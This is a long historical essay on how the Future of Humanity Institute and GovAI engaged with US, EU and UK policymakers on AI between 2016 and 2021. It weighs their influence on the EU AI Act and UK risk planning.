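In the summer of 2016 the White House asked the public for comments on AI, including its safety and its effects on society. The resulting report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, came out on 12 October, the same day as the Commons committee's report on robotics. It concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI should have little impact on current policy, and that the best preparation was to deal with existing problems of safety, security and privacy while funding long-term research.

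If FHI replied, it did not persuade the government on the main issue. FHI would have welcomed the support for long-term research, but a government that wanted a strong AI industry had other reasons to fund research.

### Jeffrey Ding on China

On 7 June 2019 Jeffrey Ding, who led GovAI's work on China while finishing his doctorate, testified to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. Congress created the commission in 2000 and receives a report from it every year. Ding had published a study of China's AI strategy in 2018, and his weekly newsletter of translations from Chinese had more than 4,000 subscribers.

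At the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Hearing on Technology, Trade, and Military-Civil Fusion* (2019), Commissioner Thea Lee opened by calling China's efforts to gain a decisive lead in AI, new materials and energy a significant threat. Ding told the commission that China was not about to overtake the United States in AI. He attributed the belief that it was to what he called the "AI abstraction problem". People used "AI" for anything from fuzzy mathematics to swarms of drones, so a claim that one country was ahead in AI might not mean very much.

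He divided national capability into parts that he could compare: what each country put into AI research and got out of it, the layers of the industry from basic software to finished products, and particular uses such as facial recognition. The table gives some of his figures.

| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Citations of AI papers in 2016, against the world average | 15% below | 83% above |
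| AI patent applications later filed in other countries too | 4% | 32% |
| Share of the world's AI workers, broadly defined | 13% | 26% |
| Share of the world's AI experts, narrowly defined | 2% | 41% |
| Share of open-source AI software, by home of the main developers | 13% | 66% |
| Share of funding for AI start-ups in 2017 | 48% | 38% |
| Facial recognition patents in 2017 | 900 | Under 150 |
| Military patents mentioning "autonomous" or "unmanned", 2003 to 2015 | Under 100 | Over 700 |

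China produced more AI papers and patents than the United States, but Ding argued that these counts were a poor guide to quality, citing an estimate that Chinese subsidies had inflated the number of patents by over 20%. His software figures matter most to his case because companies worldwide build their products on a few free tools, and whoever maintains those tools can attract talent and influence technical standards.

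Some of his evidence was weaker. He criticised a congressional paper for using China's total research spending to measure its spending on AI but then, as he admitted in a footnote, used the total research budgets of software firms to show that American companies spent far more than Chinese ones. His data on military patents end in 2015, two years before China announced its national AI plan, and armed forces don't patent everything they build.

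By Ding's own figures, more than half of all the AI companies ever founded in China had started between 2014 and 2016. A commissioner could therefore accept every number in the table, agree that China was behind, and still worry that it would catch up in the next ten years.

Ding recommended that Congress learn more before adopting an industrial policy, for example by reviving its Office of Technology Assessment. He wanted Congress to help turn American research into products instead of concentrating on stopping Chinese investment. While others talked about supremacy over China, he suggested that the government try to reduce the risk of AI accidents, partly because this would help America keep its lead. This suggestion was the closest his opening statement came to FHI's usual concerns.

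The panel was scheduled for 90 minutes on the agenda published by the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), and each of the three witnesses was due to speak for seven minutes. That left far more time for questions than Bostrom had shared with two colleagues in the Lords. Another witness, Helen Toner, was also close to FHI. She had worked at Open Philanthropy and been a research affiliate of GovAI, and was now at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET's summary of her evidence emphasises skilled people and data, and includes recommendations on immigration and technical standards.

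In its annual report of November 2019, the commission warned that Chinese uses of AI could undermine America's economic leadership and give China "an asymmetrical advantage in warfare" (quoted in TechNode, 2019). Lee had spoken of "asymmetric advantages" for America's adversaries in her opening remarks, before any witness testified, so the commission's view on this point seems to have changed little.

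TechNode's summary also notes that China had less AI talent than the United States and depended on an inferior chip industry. Ding had made the same point about talent, but he took it from published surveys that the commission's staff could have found themselves. A draft from before June that expressed more alarm than the final report would be better evidence that he had changed the commission's view.

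### Who gets invited, and for what

Bostrom and Ding had very different things to offer. UNICRI wanted diplomats to hear about AI, which they knew little about, and Bostrom could explain why it might matter enormously. Many people could have introduced the subject, but few had thought as much about the worst outcomes. However, the diplomats had nothing to decide at the side event that afternoon, so even those he convinced had no obvious next step.

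The commission had to write a report within five months, and Ding had information it could use. His figure for open-source software came from a Chinese government paper, and one of his counts of AI workers came from the research arm of Tencent, a Chinese technology company. Most American experts on AI could not read these documents in Chinese. This makes it more plausible that the commission learned something from Ding that it would otherwise have missed, even if its main conclusion stayed the same.

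The commission's interest in China was a disadvantage for FHI. Ding could recommend work on accidents at the end of a statement about patents and software, but a specialist who spent his seven minutes on human extinction would probably not have been invited back. Bostrom could speak directly about FHI's main concern because he was known for it.

A specialist's influence is also harder to credit to an institute. FHI employed Ding, and colleagues there commented on his testimony, but his language skills and newsletter were his own. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Jeffrey Ding Bio* (2023) mentions his earlier appearance and puts the newsletter's subscribers at more than 12,000. In 2023, when he no longer worked at FHI, the commission asked him back for a hearing on how China trains its workforce. Ding also lists an appearance before the Senate Intelligence Committee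 later that year.

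## The response to the European Commission's White Paper on AI, 2020

In June 2020 GovAI commented on a plan for a European law on AI, and four years later the European Union (EU) adopted one. This is the easiest of FHI's engagements to compare with a result, because GovAI's advice is public and can be checked against the law's numbered articles. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, had also published its plan before GovAI responded, so readers can see which ideas the Commission already had. But the Commission received more than a thousand responses, and GovAI's closest allies made many of the same requests, so it is hard to isolate GovAI's influence.

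### Contacts before the White Paper

On 10 October 2018, Allan Dafoe spoke at a public hearing on AI's future impact on security, held by the European Parliament's Sub-Committee on Security and Defence. According to HCSS, a Dutch think tank whose research director also spoke, Dafoe was on a panel about regulating AI in defence with Marcel Dickow of the German Institute for International and Security Affairs. Dafoe's *Select Recorded Talks* lists his talk as "Governing AI Security Risks".

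Singh (2018) reports in *AI*, a *Parliament Magazine* article about the hearing, that Dafoe thought the EU could help redirect an AI arms race by acting as a counterweight to the United States and China. Dafoe also called the governance of advanced AI the most important issue of the century. It isn't clear whether he said this to the sub-committee or to the magazine.

The hearing gave Dafoe access, but there is little reason to think it changed anything. The Parliament had already taken its position the month before, when 566 members backed a resolution calling for a ban on autonomous weapons. His talk could hardly have shaped the later AI law either, since the Commission's plan left out military AI and the law exempts military AI.

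FHI had a few other contacts with EU institutions. Dafoe lists an undated Commission workshop among his talks. According to GovAI, Miles Brundage wrote a chapter for a collection on AI by the European Parliament's Scientific Foresight Unit. He argued that AI could greatly improve human wellbeing if people managed its dangers.

The Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI asked for comments on its draft ethics guidelines between December 2018 and February 2019. CSER's comments are in Avin and Belfield's *Response to the European Commission’s High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence*. GovAI's 2019 annual report lists a joint response to the US government on AI standards but none to the EU group, so FHI probably left that response to CSER.

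### What the Commission proposed

The Commission published its White Paper, a set of ideas for legislation, on 19 February 2020. Part of it covered research, skills and investment, including a "lighthouse" research centre to attract leading scientists. The rest outlined new rules to create an "ecosystem of trust". The Commission wanted these rules to go further than voluntary commitments such as the OECD's principles.

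The White Paper proposed regulating only "high-risk" AI. An application would normally count as high-risk if it was in a risky sector, such as healthcare, transport, energy or parts of the public sector, and its use was likely to cause significant risks. Software that recommends cancer treatments would probably meet both conditions. Software that schedules hospital appointments would probably meet only the first, because a mistake would usually just waste some of a patient's time. A few uses, such as recruitment and identifying people's faces at a distance, would count as high-risk in any sector.

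Companies with high-risk systems would have to meet requirements on training data, record-keeping, information for users, accuracy, robustness and human oversight. They would also need to have each system assessed before selling it. The Commission suggested a voluntary label for all other AI.

Anyone could fill in the Commission's online questionnaire and upload a longer paper until 14 June 2020. The Commission counted 1,215 responses, including 406 from citizens, 352 from businesses and their associations, 160 from civil society, and 152 from academic and research institutions. The Lords committee on AI had received less than a fifth as many. Respondents also uploaded more than 450 papers, so it is unlikely that many officials read them all closely.

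Stefan Torges and Markus Anderljung wrote GovAI's *Consultation on the European Commission’s White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) with the rest of the team. They supported the plan, mostly suggested adjustments, and presented safety as good for business. They argued that an accident could destroy public trust in AI, much as the one at Three Mile Island had contributed to the slowdown of American nuclear power, and that surveys suggested most Europeans wanted the technology managed carefully.

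An official would have recognised little in the submission as FHI's. Torges and Anderljung wrote about "potentially catastrophic risks" but not about human extinction. The word "superintelligent" appears only in a footnote, in the title of a paper by Bostrom, Dafoe and Carrick Flynn.

### Regulatory scope

GovAI's most important objection was to how the Commission described risk. The Commission wanted to regulate sectors where significant risks "can be expected to occur" and uses where they were "likely to arise". But catastrophes are usually unlikely, so an AI system in a nuclear power station might fall outside the rules even though a single failure could be terrible. GovAI asked the Commission to define risk by both the likelihood of harm and its severity.

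Suppose, with invented figures, that software in a power station has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing an accident that costs €100 billion. A fleet of delivery robots has an even chance each year of causing €1 million of damage. The expected losses are

power station: 0.0001 × €100 billion = €10 million a year

robots: 0.5 × €1 million = €0.5 million a year

Only the robots are likely to cause harm in any given year, but the power station's expected loss is 20 times as large.

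GovAI also warned that sector-based rules might not cover systems that work in several sectors, such as cybersecurity software and personal assistants, even though these could pose more risk than systems confined to one sector. GovAI accepted that such systems were not yet common but expected AI to become more general. One of its examples was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had described only weeks earlier.

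The Commission had acknowledged that AI could affect society as a whole, but its test for high-risk AI seemed to count only harm to particular people and organisations. GovAI suggested that the test also consider harm to public interests. Software that chooses posts for a social media feed, for example, might damage democracy without clearly violating any one user's rights. GovAI advised the Commission to proceed carefully because this sort of harm is difficult to trace to its cause. It cited research that did not support many journalists' reports that YouTube's recommendations led people to ever more radical videos.

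GovAI also thought that the number of users and how often they used the system should matter. Suppose each use of an application has a one in a million chance of causing serious harm. If 300 people use it once a week, it will cause serious harm about once in 64 years. If 5 million people use it every day, it will do so about five times a day. Officials who looked only at a single use would treat both cases the same. GovAI added that counting users could reduce the burden on small companies. It admitted that scale can be hard to estimate, but regulators already try to estimate the probability of harm, which is also hard.

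### Types of requirements

GovAI agreed with the spirit of the Commission's requirements and suggested two more. One would cover AI systems that interact so closely and quickly that they can cause harm together even if each works properly alone. In the "flash crash" of 2010, for example, trading algorithms reacted to one another and American shares briefly lost about a trillion dollars in value.

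Prices soon recovered, partly because regulators had required automatic pauses in trading since the crash of 1987. GovAI worried that a similar failure in defence or cybersecurity might be irreversible. It wanted companies to test such systems in conditions that reproduced these interactions.

The other was about conflicts of interest. People may assume that a virtual assistant recommends whatever is best for them, even if its maker has programmed it to favour the company's own products. Users can't easily detect this. GovAI suggested that companies disclose how an application makes money and label advertisements and sponsored results.

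### Compliance and enforcement

GovAI supported independent assessment of high-risk systems before they went on sale. It thought letting companies assess their own systems would be inadequate where the risks might be catastrophic, and would unfairly place a heavy burden on small companies. In a footnote, it accepted that self-assessment might suit some systems if the Commission created more levels of risk.

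But nobody yet knew how to assess many of these systems properly. Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that ordinary software will do what its designers specified, but GovAI said that they could not currently do this for machine learning. It quoted RAND, an American research organisation, which had reported that testing methods were "nowhere close" to ensuring that AI was safe.

GovAI asked the Commission to fund research on testing, on the social effects of AI, and on interpretability, which means understanding why a system produces a particular output. Interpretability would help assessors predict what a system would do, and help people claiming compensation show that a system had caused their injury. Researchers did not yet agree on how to define or measure interpretability, so GovAI wanted the field to develop clear definitions and benchmarks.

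### Governance

GovAI wanted the EU to review and amend the rules regularly, because nobody could foresee how AI would develop. The Commission had already said it would do this.

The more original suggestion was a database of AI incidents, which GovAI defined as unexpected or undesired behaviour that was at least potentially harmful. Assessors could learn how systems tend to fail, and the Commission could use the reports to improve its rules. The Partnership on AI, an organisation of companies and non-profit groups, had already started such a database, but companies might not want to publicise their mistakes. GovAI suggested allowing anonymous reports, requiring reports by law or paying people who reported incidents. It pointed out that drug companies already sent regular safety reports to a central European repository.

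### International aspects

GovAI also made five suggestions about working with other countries:

- **A shared understanding of the risks.** Countries used different terms for AI safety and could misunderstand each other. The Commission could bring experts and officials together, as the Pugwash Conferences had done for Americans and Soviets during the Cold War.
- **Exchanges between regulators.** They faced similar problems and could learn from one another.
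- **Global technical standards.** The EU could have more influence in bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization, whose members include all the major powers.
- **An international incident database.** The International Atomic Energy Agency already kept one for nuclear power stations.
- **Foreign partners for the lighthouse centre.** They would share its costs, and the EU had experience of such projects from the physics laboratory CERN.

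These suggestions were the furthest from what the EU could put into a law on AI products. GovAI presented several as things to "explore" or "facilitate", so the Commission would find it hard to refuse them, and nobody else could easily tell whether it had carried them out.

### Two responses from the same circle

In *Response to the European Commission's consultation on AI* (CSER, 2020), Belfield, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues supported the Commission even more strongly than GovAI did. They mainly asked it to keep independent assessment and "not water it down". They thought developers were often not experts in the harm their systems could do, and cited Volkswagen, Boeing, Google and Amazon as companies where self-assessment had failed. They also wanted the Commission to include policing among its risky sectors and apply the rules to systems already in use.

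The Future of Life Institute's *Additional Comments on the “White Paper”* focuses on systems that keep learning after they are sold. If all of a company's voice assistants depend on one central model, the company can monitor that model as it learns. But if each of its cleaning robots learns separately in a different office, there may be thousands of different systems after a year, and an assessment of the original no longer describes any of them. The institute suggested repeated assessments, and perhaps checks on a random sample of the robots.

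Both groups also wanted more than two levels of risk. The institute described a German commission's five-level scheme, which ranged from harmless systems that needed no special rules to systems that governments should ban. GovAI had mentioned more levels only in its footnote on self-assessment.

The three organisations had close links. The Future of Life Institute had given GovAI $276,000 by the end of 2018. GovAI drew on a paper by Matthijs Maas for its request about interacting systems. Maas was a former member of its team and one of Belfield's co-authors in 2020. GovAI also drew on a paper about conflicts of interest whose lead author, Anthony Aguirre, had co-founded the Future of Life Institute. An official who saw the same request in two of these responses might have taken it for independent support, when both could have come from one person.

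### From the White Paper to the AI Act

The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The European Parliament and the member states' governments then amended it and adopted the final text in 2024. In the table, "partly adopted" covers both narrower and weaker provisions.

| GovAI's recommendation | White Paper, 2020 | Proposal, 2021 | Act, 2024 | Who else asked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Define risk by likelihood and severity | Absent | Partly adopted, as a test for adding new high-risk uses | Newly adopted as a general definition | Neither group |
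| Clarify the rules for systems that work across sectors | Absent | Partly adopted; the sector test went, but there were no rules for general-purpose AI | Newly adopted, with rules for general-purpose models | Belfield and colleagues, for multi-purpose components |
| Consider harm to public interests | Already there as a general concern, but not in the risk test | Mostly absent | Partly adopted, for elections and the largest general-purpose models | Both groups |
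| Consider the scale of use | Absent | Partly adopted, as a factor when adding high-risk uses | Partly adopted, with a further role for general-purpose models | Both groups |
| Test systems that interact closely | Absent | Partly adopted, as resilience to errors caused by other systems | Partly adopted, with some monitoring of interactions | Belfield and colleagues |
| Disclose conflicts of interest | Absent | Absent | Absent | Future of Life Institute |
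| Independent assessment before sale | Already there | Mostly dropped | Mostly dropped | Belfield and colleagues |
| Fund research on testing, interpretability and social effects | Partly there, as general support for research and testing centres | Absent | Partly adopted; the Commission must encourage benchmarks | Neither group in this form |
| Review the rules regularly | Already there | Kept | Kept | Belfield and colleagues |
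| Create a database of incidents | Absent | Partly adopted; companies must report serious incidents to authorities | Partly adopted | Belfield and colleagues; the Future of Life Institute wanted similar monitoring |
| Work with other countries on standards and regulation | Already there in general terms | Mostly absent | Partly adopted | Neither group in this detail |
| International incident database; foreign partners for the lighthouse centre | Absent | Absent | Absent | Neither group |

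The Act would probably have defined risk the same way without GovAI, although the definition looks like GovAI's clearest success. Article 3 defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, which is almost exactly what GovAI wanted, and neither of the other groups asked for it. (Belfield and colleagues thought that the Commission's approach already took account of both.) But GovAI had copied the definition from the Commission's own 2015 guidance on product safety, and the EU's 2017 law on medical devices has nearly the same wording as the Act. The definition was also missing from the Commission's proposal and only appeared when the Parliament amended the text in 2023.

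GovAI showed the most foresight about systems that work across sectors. The final AI Act has a chapter on general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. But the Commission, which received GovAI's advice, did not mention general-purpose AI in its proposal. EU governments began to add rules for it in late 2021, and the release of ChatGPT a year later made the subject impossible to avoid. GovAI's foresight is therefore poor evidence that anyone acted on its warning.

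The timing makes GovAI's influence more plausible for scale of use. The White Paper's risk test did not include it. GovAI and its allies asked for it in June 2020, and the Commission included it in the proposal ten months later. Under the proposal, the Commission must consider how widely people use a system, or are likely to, when deciding whether to add a use to the high-risk list. This is narrower than what GovAI wanted, because a company's own number of users doesn't determine whether its product is high-risk.

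The Commission was already using scale to decide how strictly to regulate technology companies. The Digital Services Act, which it proposed in December 2020, has stricter rules for online platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU. The three responses may still have helped to bring scale into the AI Act, but GovAI's share of the credit is small, since Belfield's group and the Future of Life Institute made the same argument.

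The remaining partial successes are less persuasive. GovAI's main example of harm to public interests was social media recommendations. In 2023 the Parliament voted to classify the largest platforms' recommendation systems as high-risk, but negotiators removed them from the final text. European law on medical devices already required reports of serious incidents, so the Commission had a model for that duty. The Commission did not create the shared database that made GovAI's proposal distinctive.

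In the memorandum accompanying its proposal, the Commission grouped the consultation's respondents by type and did not name GovAI. It is unclear whether the much longer impact assessment cites GovAI. GovAI listed the submission in its 2020 annual report and did not claim that it had changed anything, but it was then too early to know.

Of the responses, Cambridge's has the most distinctive match with the law. Belfield and colleagues asked the Commission to make companies keep records of the "computational resources" they used to build, test and validate AI systems. The 2021 proposal required the technical documentation for a high-risk system to describe the computational resources used to "develop, train, test and validate" it, and the final Act keeps this requirement.

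Part of the wording came from the White Paper, where the Commission had asked for records of the methods used to build, test and validate systems but had not mentioned computing power. An engineer could easily have thought of adding computing power, so its addition is only moderate evidence that someone used the response. GovAI did not request records of computing power in its own submission, but it has some claim to the idea because Belfield's group took it from *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, an April 2020 report whose 59 authors, according to GovAI, included three of its researchers and six of its affiliates.

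GovAI and Belfield's group lost the argument about independent assessment, the point Belfield's group had emphasized most. Both the proposal and the Act let companies assess most of the listed high-risk uses themselves, including recruitment software and systems that decide who gets public benefits. Some biometric systems need an outside assessor, and AI in products such as medical devices follows the existing rules for those products.

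The Commission explained that AI was changing quickly and that expertise in auditing it was only beginning to develop. GovAI had said much the same about testing methods, but concluded that the EU should fund better ones. The Commission's conclusion is understandable, since requiring outside assessment could have kept useful products off the market while companies waited for qualified assessors. But inexperienced assessors may be better than a company judging its own product, and the Commission could have required outside assessment for only the most dangerous uses at first.

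The high-risk rules have also been slow to take effect. Under amendments that entered into force in July 2026, companies must comply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

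## Secondments and UK risk planning, 2018 to 2021

FHI's work with the UK government around 2020 took two forms. Some junior researchers apparently went to work inside government, and Toby Ord sent the House of Lords a plan for managing extreme risks that included salaries. Secondments are harder to assess than written advice, because a researcher on loan to a ministry usually leaves nothing to compare with later policy, whereas anyone can compare GovAI's advice to the European Commission with the law that followed. Most of the results that people might credit to FHI's UK work date from 2021 or later, so the order of events matters a good deal in judging its influence.

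### Who went on secondment

The claim that FHI had secondees rests on Sandberg, who gives no names, dates or departments. He mentions them in his account of FHI's final years, right after several events of 2020 and 2021, so some or all of the secondments may have begun after 2020. Neither of GovAI's yearly reports for 2020 and 2021 mentions a secondment among the year's activities. The first lists papers, webinars and workshops, and in the second, acting director Ben Garfinkel writes about new funding and the move out of Oxford.

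The best-documented secondment is that of Markus Anderljung, who had co-written the response to the European Commission. According to GovAI, he was seconded to the Cabinet Office as a Senior AI Policy Specialist and advised on the UK's approach to regulating AI. His biography gives no dates, but this was almost certainly the few months in spring 2022 that he and his colleague Jonas Schuett spent on loan to the Cabinet Office's Brexit Opportunities Unit. GovAI had left Oxford the year before, so this was not an FHI secondment, and it came too late to have influenced anything the government did in 2021.

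Another secondment is mentioned incidentally in a register of interests published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which the government created only in February 2023. An appointee declared that a family member was a research scholar at GovAI and had recently finished a secondment in the department.

So no FHI secondment before 2021 can be identified by person, office and subject. There may well have been some, and they could have mattered more than all the written evidence. But nobody can credit FHI with changing a policy without knowing which policy it was and who worked on it.

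### What a secondee can change

Officials writing a policy paper first decide what problem it will address. They then draw up options, collect comments from other departments and put a recommendation to ministers. Outside experts often first see the paper when the government asks the public for comments, after ministers have ruled out most of the alternatives. A secondee can be there when officials draw up the options.

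In an invented example, four officials have three months to write a paper on AI regulation, and none of them has worked on AI. They plan to offer ministers a choice between leaving the rules alone and asking existing regulators to do more. A secondee suggests a third option, a small team to monitor the most capable systems, and drafts half a page about it. The Treasury objects to the cost, so the officials replace the proposal with a promise to keep the matter under review. Readers of the published paper would see only that promise and would not know that anyone had proposed a team.

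She would also be limited, because she would be working for the department, her permanent colleagues would outnumber her, and ministers could ignore all of them.

Confidentiality rules keep most of the secondees' work hidden. UKRI, the UK's main public funder of research, requires the fellows it places in government to follow the Civil Service Code and the Official Secrets Act. Other schemes have their own terms, but departments would rarely invite secondees who could publish their colleagues' drafts. Departments normally pass selected files to the National Archives after about 20 years, so historians may have to wait until the 2040s to see what Anderljung and Schuett did.

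The public result of their loan is weak evidence of how much influence they had. In July 2022 the government published a policy paper on AI regulation, and Anderljung considered the loan GovAI's input to that process. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of UK AI regulation, describes how the government asked existing regulators to focus on "high-risk concerns rather than hypothetical or low risks". That does not sound like a success for an organisation that studies risks many people consider hypothetical. But Anderljung may have agreed with most of the paper, or the first draft may have been much worse from his point of view.

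GovAI did not intend to make lobbying its main job either. In August 2022, Anderljung wrote in *Announcing the GovAI Policy Team* that the new team would spend some time advising and advocating, but expected "to lean heavily on other actors" for this.

### One in six

FHI held the launch of Ord's book *The Precipice* on 6 March 2020, two weeks before Britain went into lockdown. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six. It is easier to judge this number by looking at its parts, which he later sent to the Lords:

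- Unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with ours, has a 1 in 10 chance of causing one.
- Engineered pandemics and unforeseen human-made risks have a 1 in 30 chance each.
- Other human-made risks together have a 1 in 50 chance.
- Nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage have a 1 in 1,000 chance each.

All the natural risks together come to about 1 in 10,000, which is too small to affect the total. If the risks are independent, the chance of escaping all of them is

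0.9 × (29/30)² × 0.98 × 0.999³ ≈ 0.82

so the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 18%, or slightly more than one in six. Without AI it would be only about 9%. Half of the headline figure therefore comes from the entry that experts disagree about most. Ord told the Lords that these were rough personal estimates and that other experts would differ, but a single memorable fraction travels more easily than the caveat.

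Sandberg writes that the pandemic made decision-makers far more aware of global risks, and Ord now had a book to give them. Ord wrote about existential risk for the United Nations' 2020 Human Development Report. He also advised the UN Secretary-General's office on existential risk and future generations, though Sandberg doesn't say when.

Like Ord's 2014 chapter for the UK's Chief Scientific Adviser, the Human Development Report contribution was a signed text in an official publication that committed nobody to its contents. The advice to the Secretary-General's office could have had more effect, because the UN was considering what it owed to future generations. But UN officials had discussed this for decades, and Sandberg says in general terms that the book influenced UN policy but gives no example of a decision it changed.

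### Three lines of defence

In late 2020 the House of Lords set up a committee on risk assessment and risk planning. Ord gave the committee *Three lines of defence*, the most detailed policy proposal that anyone at FHI had made to Parliament. He wrote it before the government published its Integrated Review of security policy in March 2021, and FHI later numbered it as its first report of that year. The proposal probably reached the Lords in early 2021, just after the period covered here, though much of the work behind it must have been done in 2020.

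Ord built his case on the government's failure to prepare for Covid-19. He included excerpts from a paper by Sam Hilton and Caroline Baylon, research affiliates of CSER. They found that the National Security Risk Assessment, the government's internal ranking of threats, left out low-probability and emerging risks. The most recent public version had put the possible deaths from an emerging infectious disease at up to 100. Britain had a plan for pandemic influenza, but it didn't include a lockdown. Hilton and Baylon also found no set process for checking whether departments' plans were adequate.

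Ord's answer came from industry, where many large companies divide the management of risk between the people who run each part of the business, a central team that oversees them, and auditors who are independent of both. In a bank, for example, the lending department decides whether to make a loan, a risk department sets limits on that department's lending, and an auditor checks that the limits work.

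Ord wanted government departments to host eight small units that would manage extreme risks day to day, including one for AI in the business department and one for defence and cybersecurity in the Ministry of Defence. The units would belong fully to their host departments, because officials might ignore people they saw as spies from the centre.

A new Deputy National Security Adviser would then hold the departments to account. Ord thought this person needed vocal support from politicians and the head of the civil service, some independence from politics, and more interest in extreme risks than in being promoted. A National Extreme Risks Institute outside government would audit the system and recommend changes.

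| Part of the system | Staff | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Eight risk units | 24 | £2.08 million |
| Deputy National Security Adviser and Office for Risk Management | 11 | £999,000 |
| Independent institute | 13 | £1.02 million |
| Money for the first projects | Varies | £4.14 million |

Ord also wanted Britain to promise not to put AI into the systems that control its nuclear weapons, because automation could make an accidental launch more likely. The unit in the Ministry of Defence might work out how to make that promise credible, and the Deputy National Security Adviser could demand an explanation if nothing happened for a year. The institute's defence expert, who would not depend on the ministry for a job, could check whether the promise covered the right systems.

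AI projects would get £2.19 million, slightly more than half of the project money. Ord proposed a new body, perhaps at the Alan Turing Institute, where six experts would track progress in AI and its effects on society. He also wanted to create 16 posts for AI specialists across government and a scheme to bring in more specialists from outside. He suggested that universities might pay for some of this by sending doctoral students on secondment.

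He also asked for a fund to give researchers free or subsidised computing power, but did not say how much it would cost. Most recent breakthroughs in machine learning had needed more computing power than universities could afford. This pushed research towards commercial aims, such as getting people to click on advertisements, and drew leading academics into industry, which left fewer people to train the next generation. A fund could keep some of these academics in universities and let them work on safety.

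Ord was far more specific than Cotton-Barratt had been with MPs in 2016. He named eight places to put people, and said what grade they should be and what their offices would cost. He also made an argument that people who didn't share his view of AI could accept. A peer who thought a 1 in 10 chance of catastrophe from AI was absurd could still agree that somebody should check whether departments' emergency plans were any good.

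The plan's main weakness was probably its small size. Three officials working on AI could easily be overlooked in a department of thousands, and a deputy adviser with ten staff would have trouble overruling a cabinet minister. Ord saw this danger and strongly emphasised seniority and political support, though a committee would find it harder to secure the prime minister's enthusiasm for a post than to recommend one.

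In December 2021, the Lords committee published *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, which recommended a Government Chief Risk Officer in charge of a new Office for Preparedness and Resilience. This resembles the middle part of Ord's system, in which one senior person is responsible for risks across government, with help from a central office. Ord used a different job title in his evidence, but by the time of the report he and others had also publicly called for a Chief Risk Officer.

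This is a closer match than any FHI had achieved with the Lords committee on AI, because it involves a specific new post, but it doesn't show that Ord changed the committee's mind. Banks and insurers have long had chief risk officers, and Ord described his model as industry best practice. The committee could have heard the same idea from almost anyone in those industries.

### *Future Proof* and the minister's speech

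In June 2021 Ord and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, published *Future Proof*, a report on how the UK could prepare for extreme risks. The Future of Humanity Institute lists Anderljung and the biosecurity researchers Cassidy Nelson and Gregory Lewis as contributors. Sandberg's list of 11 authors also includes Hilton and CSER's Haydn Belfield.

*Future Proof* kept the three lines of defence from Ord's evidence to the Lords but put them under a Chief Risk Officer instead of a Deputy National Security Adviser. Ord had also wanted the NHS to pioneer clinical metagenomics, which identifies an unknown infection by sequencing all the genetic material in a patient's sample. He thought it would have shown at once that Covid-19 was caused by a new relative of the SARS virus. *Future Proof* proposed a £3 million prize for developing the technology.

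But this only connects one of Ord's proposals with another. Connecting either with the government would require evidence that officials used it.

*Future Proof* also had a chapter on AI, which Anderljung and Jade Leung, another early GovAI researcher, helped write. FHI's announcement describes the danger as accidents, misuse and unexpected behaviour in systems such as self-driving cars and military equipment. It recommends more funding for technical AI safety research but doesn't mention AGI, which Ord had put at the top of his list of risks for the Lords. As in the response to the European Commission, FHI's more unusual concerns were less visible when it presented its advice as practical policy.

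The report was well timed, because officials are more likely to want ideas when they have documents to write. Angus Mercer, the think tank's chief executive, pointed out that the government had already committed to an AI strategy, a resilience strategy and a biosecurity review, and asked it to make extreme risks central to all three. Since those commitments came first, *Future Proof* could be responsible only for changes to the plans' contents.

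Sandberg reports that the Paymaster General, a minister in the Cabinet Office, mentioned *Future Proof* favourably in a speech. He doesn't quote the minister or say which recommendations the minister liked. The Cabinet Office is responsible for emergency planning, so a public mention by one of its ministers counts for more than a footnote. The mention is also linked fairly directly to FHI's earlier work, through Ord and his proposal. However, ministers often praise a report without accepting its recommendations, and this one included a list of costs.

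### The Prime Minister and the AI strategy

In September 2021, Boris Johnson quoted Ord's book in a speech to the UN General Assembly, as Sandberg also notes. This was probably the most prominent mention of FHI's work by a British politician. Johnson's main aim was to persuade other countries to act on climate change, which Ord considered about a hundred times less likely than AI to cause an existential catastrophe this century.

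Johnson had also been interested in dramatic risks before the book came out. Six months earlier, in September 2019, he had asked the same assembly whether AI would bring helpful robots or "pink-eyed terminators sent back from the future to cull the human race". Ritchie and colleagues note that this did not immediately lead to any policy. The 2021 quotation shows that Johnson or a speechwriter knew Ord's work and liked a line in it, but either could have read the book without ever meeting him.

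The National AI Strategy, also published in September 2021, is more interesting because it stated government policy. It was a ten-year plan to make Britain "a global AI superpower". According to Ritchie and colleagues, the government still concentrated on the problems that the Lords had emphasised in 2018, such as bias, lack of transparency and disruption to jobs. But in a section at the end, it proposed future work on potentially catastrophic risks and said that it took the long-term risk of non-aligned AGI seriously.

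Three years earlier, the Lords committee on AI had thought the real risks were much more mundane. In 2021 the term "non-aligned AGI" was still used mainly in a small research field, whereas plenty of people who had never heard of FHI talked about AI for the common good. Ord had warned the Lords about "unaligned artificial general intelligence" earlier that year, and *Future Proof* had appeared three months before the strategy. Whoever drafted the passage had probably read or spoken to someone in that field.

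The person need not have been from FHI. CSER and researchers at OpenAI and London-based DeepMind used the same vocabulary. An official could also have learned it from Bostrom's or Ord's books, without contact with either man. Anderljung's secondment to the Cabinet Office would be the obvious explanation, but it came half a year too late.

Ritchie and colleagues don't credit any contact with FHI in their account of the strategy. Anderljung, a co-author, had worked on AI policy at FHI and would have had reason to mention a success. But their chapter is a history of regulation rather than of lobbying, so the omission is only weak evidence that there was nothing to report. The passage most likely came from the wider network, and FHI's share is unknown.

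### People who later joined government

Some of FHI's researchers later became officials or took part in official work. Jade Leung, a member of GovAI's original team in 2017, worked at OpenAI before joining what is now the UK AI Security Institute, where she became chief technology officer. The government founded the institute in 2023, after ChatGPT made ministers worry that their light-touch approach might not be enough. Anderljung became one of the vice-chairs who drafted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, four years after he helped write GovAI's advice on the law behind it.

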